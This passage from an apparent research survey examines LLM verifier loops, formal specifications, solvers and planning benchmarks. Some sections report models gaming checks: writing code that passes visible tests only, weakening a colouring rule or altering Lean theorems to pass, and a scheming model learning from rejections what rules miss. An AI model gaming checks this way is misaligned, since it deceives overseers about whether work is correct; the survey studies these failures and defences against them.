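Deleting the failed call and starting again was the worst option, and made exact repeats 2.6 times as common. These models always chose their most probable next token, so the same prompt gave the same answer. A loop that deletes its failures needs some randomness to avoid this. Li and Li's advice to discard failed proofs is still sound for Lean, because their fresh attempts were random samples.

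The models are tiny by current standards, and the larger ones in Gumaan's set copied less. A line fitted to the results reaches zero copying at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against relying on this estimate because leaving out one model at a time moves it anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. Anchoring also weakened in stronger code models, though in the Lean experiments it was still pronounced at 27 billion parameters.

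When a model can't use the feedback, preventing it from repeating an answer helps little, because its next answer will be no better informed. A more specific message or a stronger model should help more. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed 70% of the problems in a set of real responses without feedback and 89% with it. A small model went from 26% to 53%, a bigger gain that still left it below the large model's score without feedback. Similarly, in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), which used 32 hard programming problems, the two reasoning models kept improving as they received test errors, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini gained less.

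A designer can use the log to tell whether a model is copying its earlier answer or can't use the feedback. If the answers are identical from round to round, the model is probably copying. If they change but don't address the reported error, it probably can't use the message. A placebo test, which replaces the feedback with an uninformative message, gives a clearer answer.

### Fixing one error and causing another

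A model can also do what the feedback asks and still fail because the repair breaks something else. For example, the room change could push the Myrtle Beach trip over budget. A repair can even alter the problem itself, as when DeepSeek-V3.2 weakened a colouring rule.

*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) studied this trade-off in agents that receive a warning when a critic expects them to fail. Suppose a share $f$ of runs would fail without the warning, the warning rescues a share $r$ of those, and it derails a share $d$ of the runs that would have succeeded. The change in the success rate is

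$$fr-(1-f)d.$$

Suppose 20% of runs would fail without a warning ($f = 0.2$). If the warning rescues half of those runs ($r = 0.5$) but causes 15% of the otherwise successful runs to fail ($d = 0.15$), the success rate falls by 2 points. More detailed warnings can raise $d$ as well as $r$. They made results substantially worse for MiniMax-M2.1 and gave Qwen3-8B no net gain over having no warnings.

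A sound verifier keeps the model from spoiling a correct answer, because the loop stops at the first one. But a repair to a wrong answer can still break a rule that the answer had satisfied. To limit this, the controller can rerun every critic, save the best candidate so far, and list the rules that already hold as well as the broken ones. Raising the temperature or banning old answers doesn't address this failure, because the answer is already changing.

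### Training models to use a retry

Some of the repetition comes from training. Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to single questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* that after such training, a model gave the same wrong answer five times in a row in about 70% of the cases it failed.

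Models may repeat an answer after correct feedback because training concentrates probability on fewer answers. This raises the chance that two independent samples match, $\sum_y q(y)^2$, where $q(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time, two samples will match at least 81% of the time. The same concentration hurts blind resampling, which also depends on varied answers.

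Liu, Wang and colleagues then trained models on sequences of attempts. After each wrong answer the model received only the message "try again", and it lost some reward for repeating itself. The share of mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved within five attempts rose from 79.7% with ordinary training to 88.5%. Since the message contained no information about the error, the gain came from learning to make a different attempt rather than learning to read diagnostics.

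*Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) found no such benefit with the same 3-billion-parameter model. Training on up to eight attempts gave no clear advantage when the model could retry, and lowered its accuracy when it had only one attempt. Liu, Song and colleagues used easier school-level problems and didn't penalise repetition, either of which might explain the difference. They also evaluated at temperature 0, so their resampling score is close to a single-attempt score.

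*ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) rewards each attempt separately during training, so a model that fails and then succeeds earns credit only for the successful attempt. A method that rewarded the whole sequence, including the failed attempt, did worse. During training, the share of retries that exactly repeated the failed answer fell to near zero for the 4-billion-parameter model, and less for a smaller one. Its accuracy on first attempts, averaged over seven benchmarks, was 31.0%, compared with 28.8% after standard training.

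Dao and colleagues also compared retries with independent attempts on AIME 2025, using Qwen3-1.7B, apparently before any of this training. The model either answered independently each time or answered in pairs, making the second attempt after being told the first was wrong. Independent attempts did slightly better when the total number of responses was small. When it was large, the pairs matched the success rate of 2,048 independent responses with roughly 1,200, about 1.7 times fewer.

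This is evidence that a retry can beat a fresh attempt, but few loops run for over a thousand attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 2,048 random guesses would include the right one 87% of the time, so part of the advantage may come from avoiding repeated guesses. The count also excludes the longer prompts that retries need.

### Sequential searches that work

Model-driven discovery is a more favourable setting for building on earlier attempts. A model repeatedly improves a program or solution, and a checker scores each version instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) compared 12 sequential designs with independent attempts on five tasks, using the same number of tokens for each. The models included Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

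On every task, several sequential designs beat independent attempts, but which ones did so varied by task and model. Most did better than independent attempts at finding a short route through 100 cities but worse at packing 26 circles into a square. The comparison also favours sequential designs because it sets the best of 12 against two kinds of independent prompt, and a user wouldn't know in advance which design to choose.

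The candidates again became more alike during the search. Rules that rejected near-duplicates made them more varied but didn't reliably improve the results. For circle packing, the average best score was 2.44 without such a rule and between 2.04 and 2.34 with one, though the uncertainty is large. A search needs variety when it is stuck on a bad approach, but variety may hurt once it has settled on a good one.

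The quality of the first 15 or so candidates predicted the final score better than their variety did. Sakarvadia and colleagues therefore spent part of the budget on independent attempts, then refined only the best. This beat both purely independent and purely sequential search on the same total budget. It also improved three leading discovery systems by 2% to 21%.

If the critics in a verifier loop can rank failed answers, for example by the number of broken constraints, the loop could start with several independent attempts and give the model feedback only on the most promising one.

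## What happens when the checker or the formal specification is wrong?

A sound checker guarantees only that an answer obeys its specification. Kambhampati and colleagues write that any plan VAL accepts is "guaranteed correct by its model", where the model is the written rules of the domain. Those rules can be wrong in two ways.

### One trip, two faults

The traveller to Myrtle Beach wanted a three-day trip from 13 to 15 March for at most $1,400. Suppose a language model translates this request into rules for the critics and leaves out the budget. A $1,700 itinerary then passes every critic, and the system returns it as verified.

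If the translation keeps the budget but turns "3-day trip" into three nights, the rules require both a flight home on 15 March and a room in Myrtle Beach that same night. No itinerary can satisfy both, so the loop rejects every candidate and reports "no solution found". A complete solver wouldn't help, because it would correctly prove that the rules have no solution. Sarkar's roster problems had the same fault when the model wrote a staffing rule stricter than the text.

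The user has a fair chance of noticing the invented rule, because people do take three-day trips to the beach. The missing rule may go unnoticed until the traveller adds up the bill.

If the checker is missing a rule, retrying makes it more likely that the system returns a plan that breaks that rule. Suppose 5% of the model's itineraries satisfy every rule and another 15% fail only on the budget. With the correct rules, ten independent attempts find a good itinerary 40% of the time and never return a bad one. If the checker lacks the budget rule, one attempt returns an over-budget itinerary 15% of the time, and ten attempts return one 67% of the time. The chance of getting a good itinerary in ten attempts falls to 22%, because the search stops at the first itinerary that passes, even if it is over budget.

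Feedback may do more damage than these independent attempts suggest. If a critic flags a room's minimum stay, the model swaps the room and may choose a more expensive one. With the invented rule, extra attempts only waste money.

### Where the checker comes from

A handwritten checker is only as accurate as the document it is based on. In the telephone-company test of *interwhen*, the written policy allowed "at most" 2 GB of extra data where the benchmark required exactly 2 GB, so a checker that followed the policy would have enforced the wrong rule.

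Other checkers come from a benchmark, like the scoring code that the Arizona State group used as critics. The original calendar scorer accepted only one answer per problem. If the group hadn't corrected it, the loop would have rejected some valid meeting times and told the model to try again. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* says in its abstract that every output is guaranteed correct, but later says only that the critics deem each solution correct, which is more accurate.

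A language model can also write the critics. The same group gave GPT-4-Turbo the purpose of each critic, the functions it could call and the format of the plans. After small repairs to syntax and function calls, which a compiler could have prompted automatically, the critics worked as well as the benchmark's own. This is encouraging for tasks with explicit rules, but the comparison can't reveal a rule missing from both sets of critics.

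When nobody can list the rules, a system can try to learn them from examples. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) gave a model answers labelled right or wrong and had it write short Python checks that separate the two. Over 20 steps, they used one prompt to find loopholes that let wrong answers through and restrictions that blocked right ones, and another to edit the code. The final sets of checks had one to six functions.

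The table shows F1 scores for the checks GPT-5.4 wrote. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the checks accept, and a perfect score is 100. GPT-4.1 wrote the labelled answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the ones in the last column.

| Task | First draft | After the search | Same checks, other model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
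| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| ComplexFuncBench (calling functions) | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 28.5 | 42.6 | 37.1 |

The first-draft checkers were worse than their scores make them look. GPT-4.1 got 36.7% of the AIME problems right, so a checker that rejected every answer would score exactly 38.8 if, as seems likely from the numbers, the scores are averages over right and wrong answers. The first drafts from three of the five models that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tried scored 38.8. The 49.7 in the last column also looks like the score of a checker that gives every answer the same verdict, since the first drafts from four of the five models scored 49.7 there.

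Checks on format and structure, which a wrong answer can easily pass, were the most common kind before the search and became more common during it. Still, letting GPT-4.1 run the learned checks on its drafts raised its score by 1.6 points on ComplexFuncBench and 17.0 on IFBench, where the instructions are explicit.

*Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (Zhang, Jones and colleagues, 2026) combines many poor checkers instead of searching for one good set. GPT-5.4 wrote 50 imperfect programs for each of 26 design tasks, such as a bedroom with symmetric nightstands. A user labelled about ten layouts per task, and an algorithm weighted the programs' votes using these labels and the programs' patterns of agreement on unlabelled layouts. The combined checker's average F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.84 for rooms and 0.79 for posters, while panels of language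 models judging the layouts directly reached at most 0.49 and 0.59. But on two of the poster tasks the combined checker scored only 0.38 and 0.46, and a user with ten labelled examples would have had trouble identifying these as the tasks where it did poorly.

### How accurate is formalization?

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes a checker that Amazon Web Services sells to companies whose chatbots answer questions about written policies. A language model translates the policy into logical rules. When the chatbot answers a question, three models each translate the answer into premises and a conclusion. If the translations agree, an SMT solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules.

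A solver can catch mistakes that a language model misses when it reads the text. In one example, a park charges 75% of its $50 fee in the low season, gives seniors a discount, adds a processing fee and a tax, and accepts credits that visitors can buy cheaply. A chatbot tells a senior that $35.40 is not enough to get in. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged that answer correct, but the solver found that a visitor who uses credits pays $35.34.

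In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), Cook, one of the paper's authors, says that the product "can verify accuracy by up to 99%". The paper reports 99.4% for soundness, a narrower measure that An and colleagues define as the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals. A checker that approved nothing would therefore score 100%.

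They tested the product three times on each of 563 answers to questions about policy documents, and no human reviewed the translated policies. Of the 1,689 decisions, 1,131 were about right answers and 558 were about wrong ones.

| Checker | Wrong answers approved | Right answers approved | Approved answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's, one translation | 27 | 317 | 92.2% |
| Amazon's, three translations that must agree | 10 | 169 | 94.4% |
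| Three language-model judges that must agree | 30 | 366 | 92.4% |
| One language-model judge with extended reasoning | 49 | 622 | 92.7% |

Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrongful approvals, but also nearly half of the rightful ones. This strict version approved only 14.9% of the right answers, while the single judge approved almost four times as many. An approval from the strict version was only slightly stronger evidence that an answer was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 8.3 compared with 6.3 for the single judge, and the difference could be due to chance.

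An and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that a wrongful approval is far worse for a bank or an airline than a needless rejection, since a rejected answer can be revised or referred to a person. That is reasonable, but a "proved" answer has been proved only against a translation that is sometimes wrong. Because the solver's logic is sound, the ten wrongful approvals almost certainly come from translation errors. The researchers also made most of the wrong answers mechanically, for instance by deleting a condition, and a real chatbot's errors may be harder to catch.

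### Passing the check without doing the job

A checker's mistakes matter more inside a loop, because the loop keeps any answer the checker approves. An and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.7 revise answers up to ten times, using feedback from one checker at a time. Human annotators had marked 14 of the questions as unanswerable from the source text, and the researchers counted any approved answer to those as an error.

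| Checker in the loop | Answers approved before revision | Approved after up to ten revisions | Unanswerable questions approved, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's, three translations | 10.5% | 23.6% | 1 |
| Three language-model judges | 23.8% | 77.6% | 9 |
| One language-model judge | 42.0% | 99.8% | 14 |
| A language model checking each span of text | 38.7% | 100% | 14 |

The two lenient checkers ended up approving nearly everything, so a designer who watched only the approval rate would think the loop worked almost perfectly. The panel of three judges rejected 46% of the answers that the span-by-span checker had passed, but it also rejects many correct answers, so the unanswerable questions are better evidence.

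The same caution applies to Amazon's checker. On real policies from six businesses, three rounds of its feedback raised the share of answers it approved from 9% to 46%, but no independent evaluation confirmed that the newly approved answers were correct.

In the layout study, Zhang and colleagues ran loops of up to ten rounds on five room-design tasks, and a human evaluator then judged 25 layouts per task.

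- With no checker, 23.4% of the layouts matched the description.
- With GPT-5.4 judging a picture of each layout, 40.8% did.
- With the combined programs and detailed messages, 89.6% did.

In one task, the picture-judging loop did no better than the unchecked generator (12% against 14%), even though it averaged almost seven rounds per layout. GPT-5.4 accepted many layouts that the evaluator rejected.

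On another task, the combined programs probably made the opposite error and rejected good room layouts. When they returned only a pass or fail, the loop used all ten rounds every time, yet the evaluator approved every final layout.

A loop selects for passing the checker, so it can return wrong answers that pass, even when the model doesn't intend to cheat. İşcan's small models wrote programs that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones, and DeepSeek-V3.2 got its answer past the solver by weakening the colouring rule.

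### Having people approve the rules

Kambhampati and colleagues rely mainly on a human expert to correct the rules once per domain. An and colleagues tried this on the refund policy of the airline Ryanair, with 62 test questions. Before the review, the checker approved 2 of 18 wrong answers and 11 of 44 right ones. Afterwards it approved none of the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones. The improvement is plausible but not precisely measured, because the reviewers had used some of the questions while revising the rules, and approving none of 18 wrong answers is compatible with a true rate of approving wrong answers as high as 15%. The review took several hours.

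It revealed faults that no solver could resolve. The policy offers a refund for a delay of five hours or more but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who flew anyway still qualifies. It also denies refunds to people who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions later. The automatic translation didn't recognise these as exceptions, so it produced one rule that denies a refund to everyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated and another that grants one to everyone denied boarding. A passenger denied boarding on such a flight falls under both, so the system labelled the case "impossible", meaning that its facts contradict the rules, and returned the two conflicting rules. The rule denying refunds is stricter than the document, like the invented rule in the travel example.

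Reviewers can also approve rules that they have misread. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked people to review changes to the policies that control who can access what in a cloud system. On the hardest part of the task, 39% of answers were correct without the tool being tested, which describes in readable form the requests a policy allows, and 93% were correct with it. So a reviewer's approval of formal rules is weak evidence that the rules are correct unless the reviewer can see what they permit.

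Having an expert approve the rules once per domain also misses faults in individual requests. Even if the expert approved every rule about flights and rooms, the model could still leave out one traveller's budget. For this, Kambhampati and colleagues rely on the user, who helps complete the specification for each problem.

### Formalizing more than once

Translating a requirement several times independently can expose ambiguity in its wording. Hall and Eiers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalize each of their 64 haemodialysis requirements five times, then used Z3 to look for a state of the machine that two versions treat differently. The versions disagreed on 12 requirements. For example, one requirement covered flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the next "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations differed at exactly 200. After the model rewrote the 12 sentences, all the versions agreed. This agreement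 shows only that the new wording is clear, so the user still has to confirm that the model chose the right reading.

Checking the rules for contradictions is a much weaker test. Hall and Eiers also planted one fault in each of the 64 requirements, such as reversing what the machine must do when the fluid is too cold. Every faulty set remained consistent, so this check found none of the faults. Comparison with the original formulas caught 63 of the 64, but a designer who had trustworthy originals wouldn't need the test.

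Another way to get a second formal version of a rule is to translate the first back into English and then into logic again. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, did this for 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A solver compared the two versions, which matched for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the body of law. When a model diagnosed which step had gone wrong and repaired only that step, the share rose to between 79% and 95%.

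Two matching translations can still both be wrong. If the first translation drops "unless an officer directs otherwise", the English generated from it will lack the phrase too, and the second translation will match the first. Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model to compare the original English with the regenerated English. It flagged about 16% of the rules whose translations matched as unrelated to the original or contradicting it, compared with 29% of those whose translations didn't match. The small model also makes mistakes on legal text, so the 16% is rough, but the round trip clearly misses some errors.

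Checking a formalization against concrete examples can catch errors that repetition misses. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* describes a method in which the model produces specific examples for a problem and a solver checks the formalization against them. For the Myrtle Beach trip, one example of a $1,700 itinerary that should fail would expose the missing budget. But the same model writes both the rules and the examples and may misread the request the same way twice, so an example from the user would be better evidence.

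### What a loop can oversee

Some requirements are hard to write as rules. Hall and Eiers' formulas describe the machine at one moment, so "the blood pump stops and remains stopped" became a statement about the pump's current state. Other formal languages can express time, but none helps when people don't notice a requirement until they see it broken. The bedroom task asked for symmetric nightstands but didn't say they belong beside the head of the bed, because everyone assumes it. Vague rules also cause trouble. In AgentSafetyBench, the verifiers read the policy cautiously, which made the agent safer but less helpful.

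In program verification, the formal copy of a program may not match the real one. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a workflow that translates a program, its specification and the behaviour of its libraries into the language of an established verifier. Not all of these translations are formally proved, so the paper calls the result "formal program reasoning" rather than end-to-end verification.

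Kambhampati and colleagues use soft critics to judge style and preference. A soft critic can flag a schedule as exhausting, which no rule covers. Because its approval certifies nothing, its errors only waste an attempt or lead to a poor suggestion. The arrangement fails if a designer treats a soft critic's approval as proof, as happened in the loops with lenient judges. It would also help to show the user any objections that remain when the hard critics accept an answer.

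All this limits how much a verifier loop can help oversee a model. The loop is good at enforcing explicit limits on actions, such as a spending cap or a ban on deleting records without confirmation. This doesn't require trusting the model, and the loop records which rule each rejected action broke. But it can't detect harm the model does through permitted actions, or judge whether the model's stated reasons are honest.

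Detailed feedback has a drawback here that it doesn't have in travel planning. A model that was trying to get something past the checker would learn from each rejection what the rules cover and, by elimination, what they miss. Capping the number of attempts limits how much it can learn. It also makes sense for a person to look first at the answers that took many rounds to pass. Those tend to come from problems the model rarely gets right, where an accepted answer is more likely to be a wrong one that the rules failed to catch.

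## When is it better to call a solver or to trust the model alone?

Writing the rules is often most of the work in building a verifier loop, and once the rules exist, a solver may be able to find the answer directly. The strongest reasoning models now solve many planning problems in one attempt, with no checker. A designer should compare the loop with a solver, with the model alone, and with a newer approach in which the model writes a general program and proves that it always works.

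### Translating the problem for a solver

When a solver fits the problem, a model alone is unlikely to do better. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) report that the planner Fast Downward solved all 600 standard Blocksworld problems on a personal computer, in about a quarter of a second each. o1-preview, the early release of OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 587, took 40 seconds per problem and cost $42 per hundred problems.

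Kambhampati and colleagues conceded this, but replied that many real problems don't fit a solver's language. They cited Mars rover planning and scheduling for the Deep Space Network, NASA's antennas for distant spacecraft. People plan the network's schedule together on a shared board.

The reply is fair for such missions, but it doesn't apply to most of the problems researchers have used to test the loop. Blocksworld is a PDDL domain. A few lines of code can solve a calendar problem by trying every hour. Even the travel critics check constraints such as total cost and minimum stays, which a constraint solver can handle. A solver would probably have worked on these problems too, if someone had translated them correctly.

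When calling a solver fails, the cause is usually the model's translation of the problem into code. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) compared GPT-4o reasoning in words with GPT-4o translating the problem into Python or the logic language Prolog for a solver to answer.

| Task | Reasoning in words | Python and solver | Prolog and solver |
|---|---|---|---|
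| School arithmetic, worked backwards from the answer | 90.3% | 87.5% | 87.8% |
| School arithmetic with large numbers | 69.1% | 72.6% | 78.0% |
| Zebra puzzles, easy | 77.9% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Zebra puzzles, hard | 8.9% | 62.1% | 44.0% |
| Combining facts to reach a conclusion | 81.8% | not tested | 27.4% |

A Zebra puzzle gives clues about a row of houses, such as that Peter lives directly to the left of the person who eats spaghetti, and asks who lives where. Six houses with six features each allow about $10^{17}$ arrangements, but each clue translates into roughly one line of code, and the solver searches the arrangements. CodeLlama-13B, a much weaker model than GPT-4o, solved 20% of the hard puzzles by writing Python, more than twice the share GPT-4o solved by reasoning in words.

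The last task needs little search, but its conclusions depend on everyday knowledge that the text leaves out, and a Prolog program can't use that knowledge unless someone writes it as rules. He and Wang conclude that a solver helps when a problem states nearly everything needed to solve it and has many combinations to search.

The solver's advantage on puzzles has probably shrunk since then. In the *interwhen* tests, Qwen3-30B solved 79% of the largest Zebra puzzles without help, and in Sarkar's study, Gemma 4 reasoning alone beat every version that used a solver.

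He and Wang also sent syntax errors back to the model for up to ten attempts, which makes the translation step a small verifier loop. On arithmetic with large numbers, this raised GPT-4o's Prolog score from 49% to 71%. With one worked example in the prompt, the model scored 73% on its first attempt. Retries didn't change its Prolog score on Zebra puzzles, since an interpreter doesn't detect clues that the model has mistranslated.

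### A perfect plan for the wrong puzzle

*SokoBench* tests whether a planner helps when a puzzle needs almost no search. Each map is a straight corridor, 5 to 100 squares long, with a player at one end, a goal at the other and a box in between, so the player only has to make the right number of moves. Working alone, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B became much less accurate once a solution needed more than about 25 moves.

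The paper's explanation is that the models lose count. If a model makes a mistake with probability $p$ at each square, it gets a corridor of length $\ell$ right with probability about $(1-p)^\ell$. A 2% error rate per square would give 60% accuracy at 25 squares and 13% at 100.

In the second experiment, GPT-5-mini wrote the PDDL problem file and a planner found the moves, using Sokoban rules that a person had written and checked. Accuracy improved only modestly. Syntax errors occurred seven times in 320 runs. Much more often, the file was valid but described the wrong corridor, and the planner returned a correct plan for that corridor. The model also did worse on vertical corridors, where every square is on a new line.

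*SokoBench* takes the small gain as a sign of limits built into the models. That may be true, but the experiment also had the model write the PDDL file, which was unnecessary. The map is already a grid of symbols, so an ordinary script could count the squares and write the file without mistakes.

Translation works better when the model starts from text. La Malfa and colleagues used a team of LLM agents to write and repair PDDL, then passed it to a planner. On the PlanBench tasks, this raised GPT-5-mini's average from 76.6% to 91.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 74.7% to 89.7%. The planner made up for these models' planning errors, but Gemini 3 Flash made too few errors to need it.

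### Proving one program for every problem

A planner starts from scratch on every problem, whereas each proved program in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* covers a whole domain. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote the programs in Lean.

One of the study's domains is Spanner. A man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where he has to tighten some loose nuts, and each spanner he finds on the way works only once. The general strategy is to pick up every spanner and use a different one for each nut. If $\pi_{s,g}$ is the plan that the program returns for starting state $s$ and goal $g$, the theorem to prove is

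$$\forall s,g:\ \text{Valid}(s,g)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{Runs}(\pi_{s,g},s)\ \wedge\ \text{Reaches}(\pi_{s,g},s,g).$$

The theorem is that, for every valid problem, the plan breaks no precondition and ends at the goal. A person has to define "valid". For Spanner, the definition requires at least as many spanners as nuts and a path without cycles. Without the first condition, the theorem would be false, because some problems would have no solution.

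The method is itself a verifier loop, with a program as the candidate instead of a plan. Lean checks that the program compiles, VAL checks its plans for six small problems, and Lean then checks the proof. Each tool's errors go back to the model. All 13 programs passed the first two checks within two attempts, partly because the researchers supplied strategies from earlier work. Seven of the proofs succeeded within four attempts. For the other six domains, the model replied that a complete proof was too complex to write at once, so the researchers had it write an outline and prove the parts separately. Five of those six proofs then succeeded, after 11 to 45 calls to the model. The proof for the delivery domain Transport failed, although the program solved every test problem the researchers gave it.

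Writing the program and proof took between 9 and 54 minutes per domain. Four of the proved domains (Blocksworld, Spanner, Rovers and the elevator domain Miconic) also appear in the benchmark by Corrêa and colleagues, with 45 tasks each. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 131 of those 180 tasks, and the best planner solved 135. The proved programs should solve all 180 if the tasks meet the programs' constraints.

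The theorem doesn't guarantee a short plan. The approach suits domains that have a simple general strategy. Sokoban has no known strategy of this kind and isn't among the thirteen domains.

Models that write Lean also sometimes change the theorem or assume what they should prove. The researchers therefore check that the theorem's text is unchanged, reject code that alters Lean's notation, look for extra axioms, and recheck the finished file from scratch.

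### Reasoning models without a checker

Language models became abruptly better at planning on their own with o1. In the 2024 study by Valmeekam and colleagues, the best older model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the Blocksworld problems, and no older model reached 5% on the renamed version. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the original problems, 52.8% of the renamed ones, and 37.3% when random strings replaced the names.

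o1-preview did much worse on 110 larger Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 moves, solving 23.6%. It also usually failed to recognise impossible problems. Of 100 problems whose goals had been changed so that no plan could reach them, it identified 27 as impossible, wrote a full plan for 54, and returned an empty plan for the rest. In the version with random names, it wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

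Two years later, Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly beat the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, on Corrêa and colleagues' much harder tasks, but the results varied widely by domain. Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the tracks of the 2023 International Planning Competition, had 30 minutes per task, and the model had one attempt.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, names scrambled |
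|---|---|---|---|
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Miconic (elevators) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Total of 360 | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Several of the plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found a valid elevator plan with 1,729. This seems to contradict *SokoBench*, where models lost count after about 25 moves. One likely reason for the difference is that PDDL names every location, so a model never has to count identical symbols. The *SokoBench* models were also weaker.

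Memory could explain part of Gemini's success with scrambled names, because Gemini often identified the original domain in its written reasoning. But it never did so for Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner, and it solved only seven fewer tasks across those four domains when the names were scrambled.

The planner and the model do well in different domains, and using the better of the two in each domain would have solved 279 tasks. Someone who already has PDDL files could therefore run the planner first, give the model only the tasks that the planner fails to solve, and check the results with VAL. Starting with the planner saves computing resources, because it ran on a single processor core and usually needed seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, for example, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run.

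### Planning while acting

Results are much less impressive for weaker models and for agents that act as they go. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gave four models 50 tasks in plain English, ten of them impossible, and checked every action against a hidden PDDL model. When the models wrote a complete plan first, the best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When they acted step by step and one illegal action ended the attempt, no combination solved more than 40%.

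The agents mostly acted without checking the current state, and most failures came from an action whose preconditions didn't hold. Acting should have been at least as easy as planning, since an agent can write a whole plan before carrying it out and can also check the state at any time. Elaborate prompting methods used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct request, with no clear gain. The models recognised impossible tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts.

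The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and fairly old, so these scores are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. But the benchmark reveals a use for a verifier that a test of complete plans would miss. If a program checked each action before the agent carried it out, it would reject fatal mistakes and the agent could try again.

### What remains of the claim that models can't plan

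The 2024 claim that language models can't plan is no longer true of the best models' abilities. They keep up with competition-winning planners, even when the names in a problem are meaningless, so they can plan in any ordinary sense of the word.

Reasoning models write more for harder questions, so the argument from constant time per token doesn't apply to them either. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning for the scrambled tasks than for the ordinary ones, and sometimes reached its 65,536-token limit.

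Kambhampati's group accepted much of this early on. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* calls older models approximate retrievers and o1 an approximate reasoner, which can adjust its computation to the question. It concludes that reasoning models can replace older ones inside the loop as "significantly better–but still fallible–generators". This distinction keeps the 2024 claim defensible by limiting it to models that answer without reasoning at length. The narrower claim may well be true, but it matters little to someone choosing a system today.

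Some evidence suggests that the loop still helps such models. *SokoBench* cites earlier results in which o1-preview solved 10–12% of Sokoban problems alone and about 43% in an LLM-Modulo system, at a much higher cost. Extra attempts may account for part of that gain.

Kambhampati also sees the loop as related to reasoning models. The abstract of his Harvey Mudd College talk, *(How) Do LLMs Reason?*, traces these models to two ideas. One is to do more work when answering, which includes generating and testing candidates as LLM-Modulo does. The other is to train the model on worked-out solutions. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati and colleagues add that people shouldn't assume a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. If they are right, the plan still needs to be checked even when the reasoning is convincing.

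The argument for using a checker has held up better than the claim about models' ability. Gemini failed on 115 of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks, and without VAL a user would have trouble telling its bad plans from its good ones. Classical planners are also still decisively better at finding the shortest plan. A planner can prove that no plan exists, while the tested models only occasionally recognised when this was the case.

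### Moving the verifier into training

Developers also use verifiers to train better generators. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model answers many problems, a program checks each answer, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained open models this way to write Dafny programs. Few verified programs exist to learn from, and the verifier makes up for that by checking whatever the model writes.

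Tan used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization and variants of it. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the score

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If two of eight programs pass, the average is 0.25, each passing program scores about +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. Training raises the probability of answers with positive scores and lowers that of the others. If all eight fail, there is no difference between them to learn from. Training of this kind therefore has the same trouble as blind resampling with problems that the model never solves.

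In the original LLM-Modulo proposal, Kambhampati and colleagues had already argued that models can't improve by training on plans they have judged themselves, but that plans accepted by sound critics would make better training data. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) uses a solver's feedback to train a model for planning. It tests the model on four PlanBench domains, and also on logic puzzles and Natural Plan's trip-planning and calendar-scheduling problems to see whether the training carries over to problems outside those domains.

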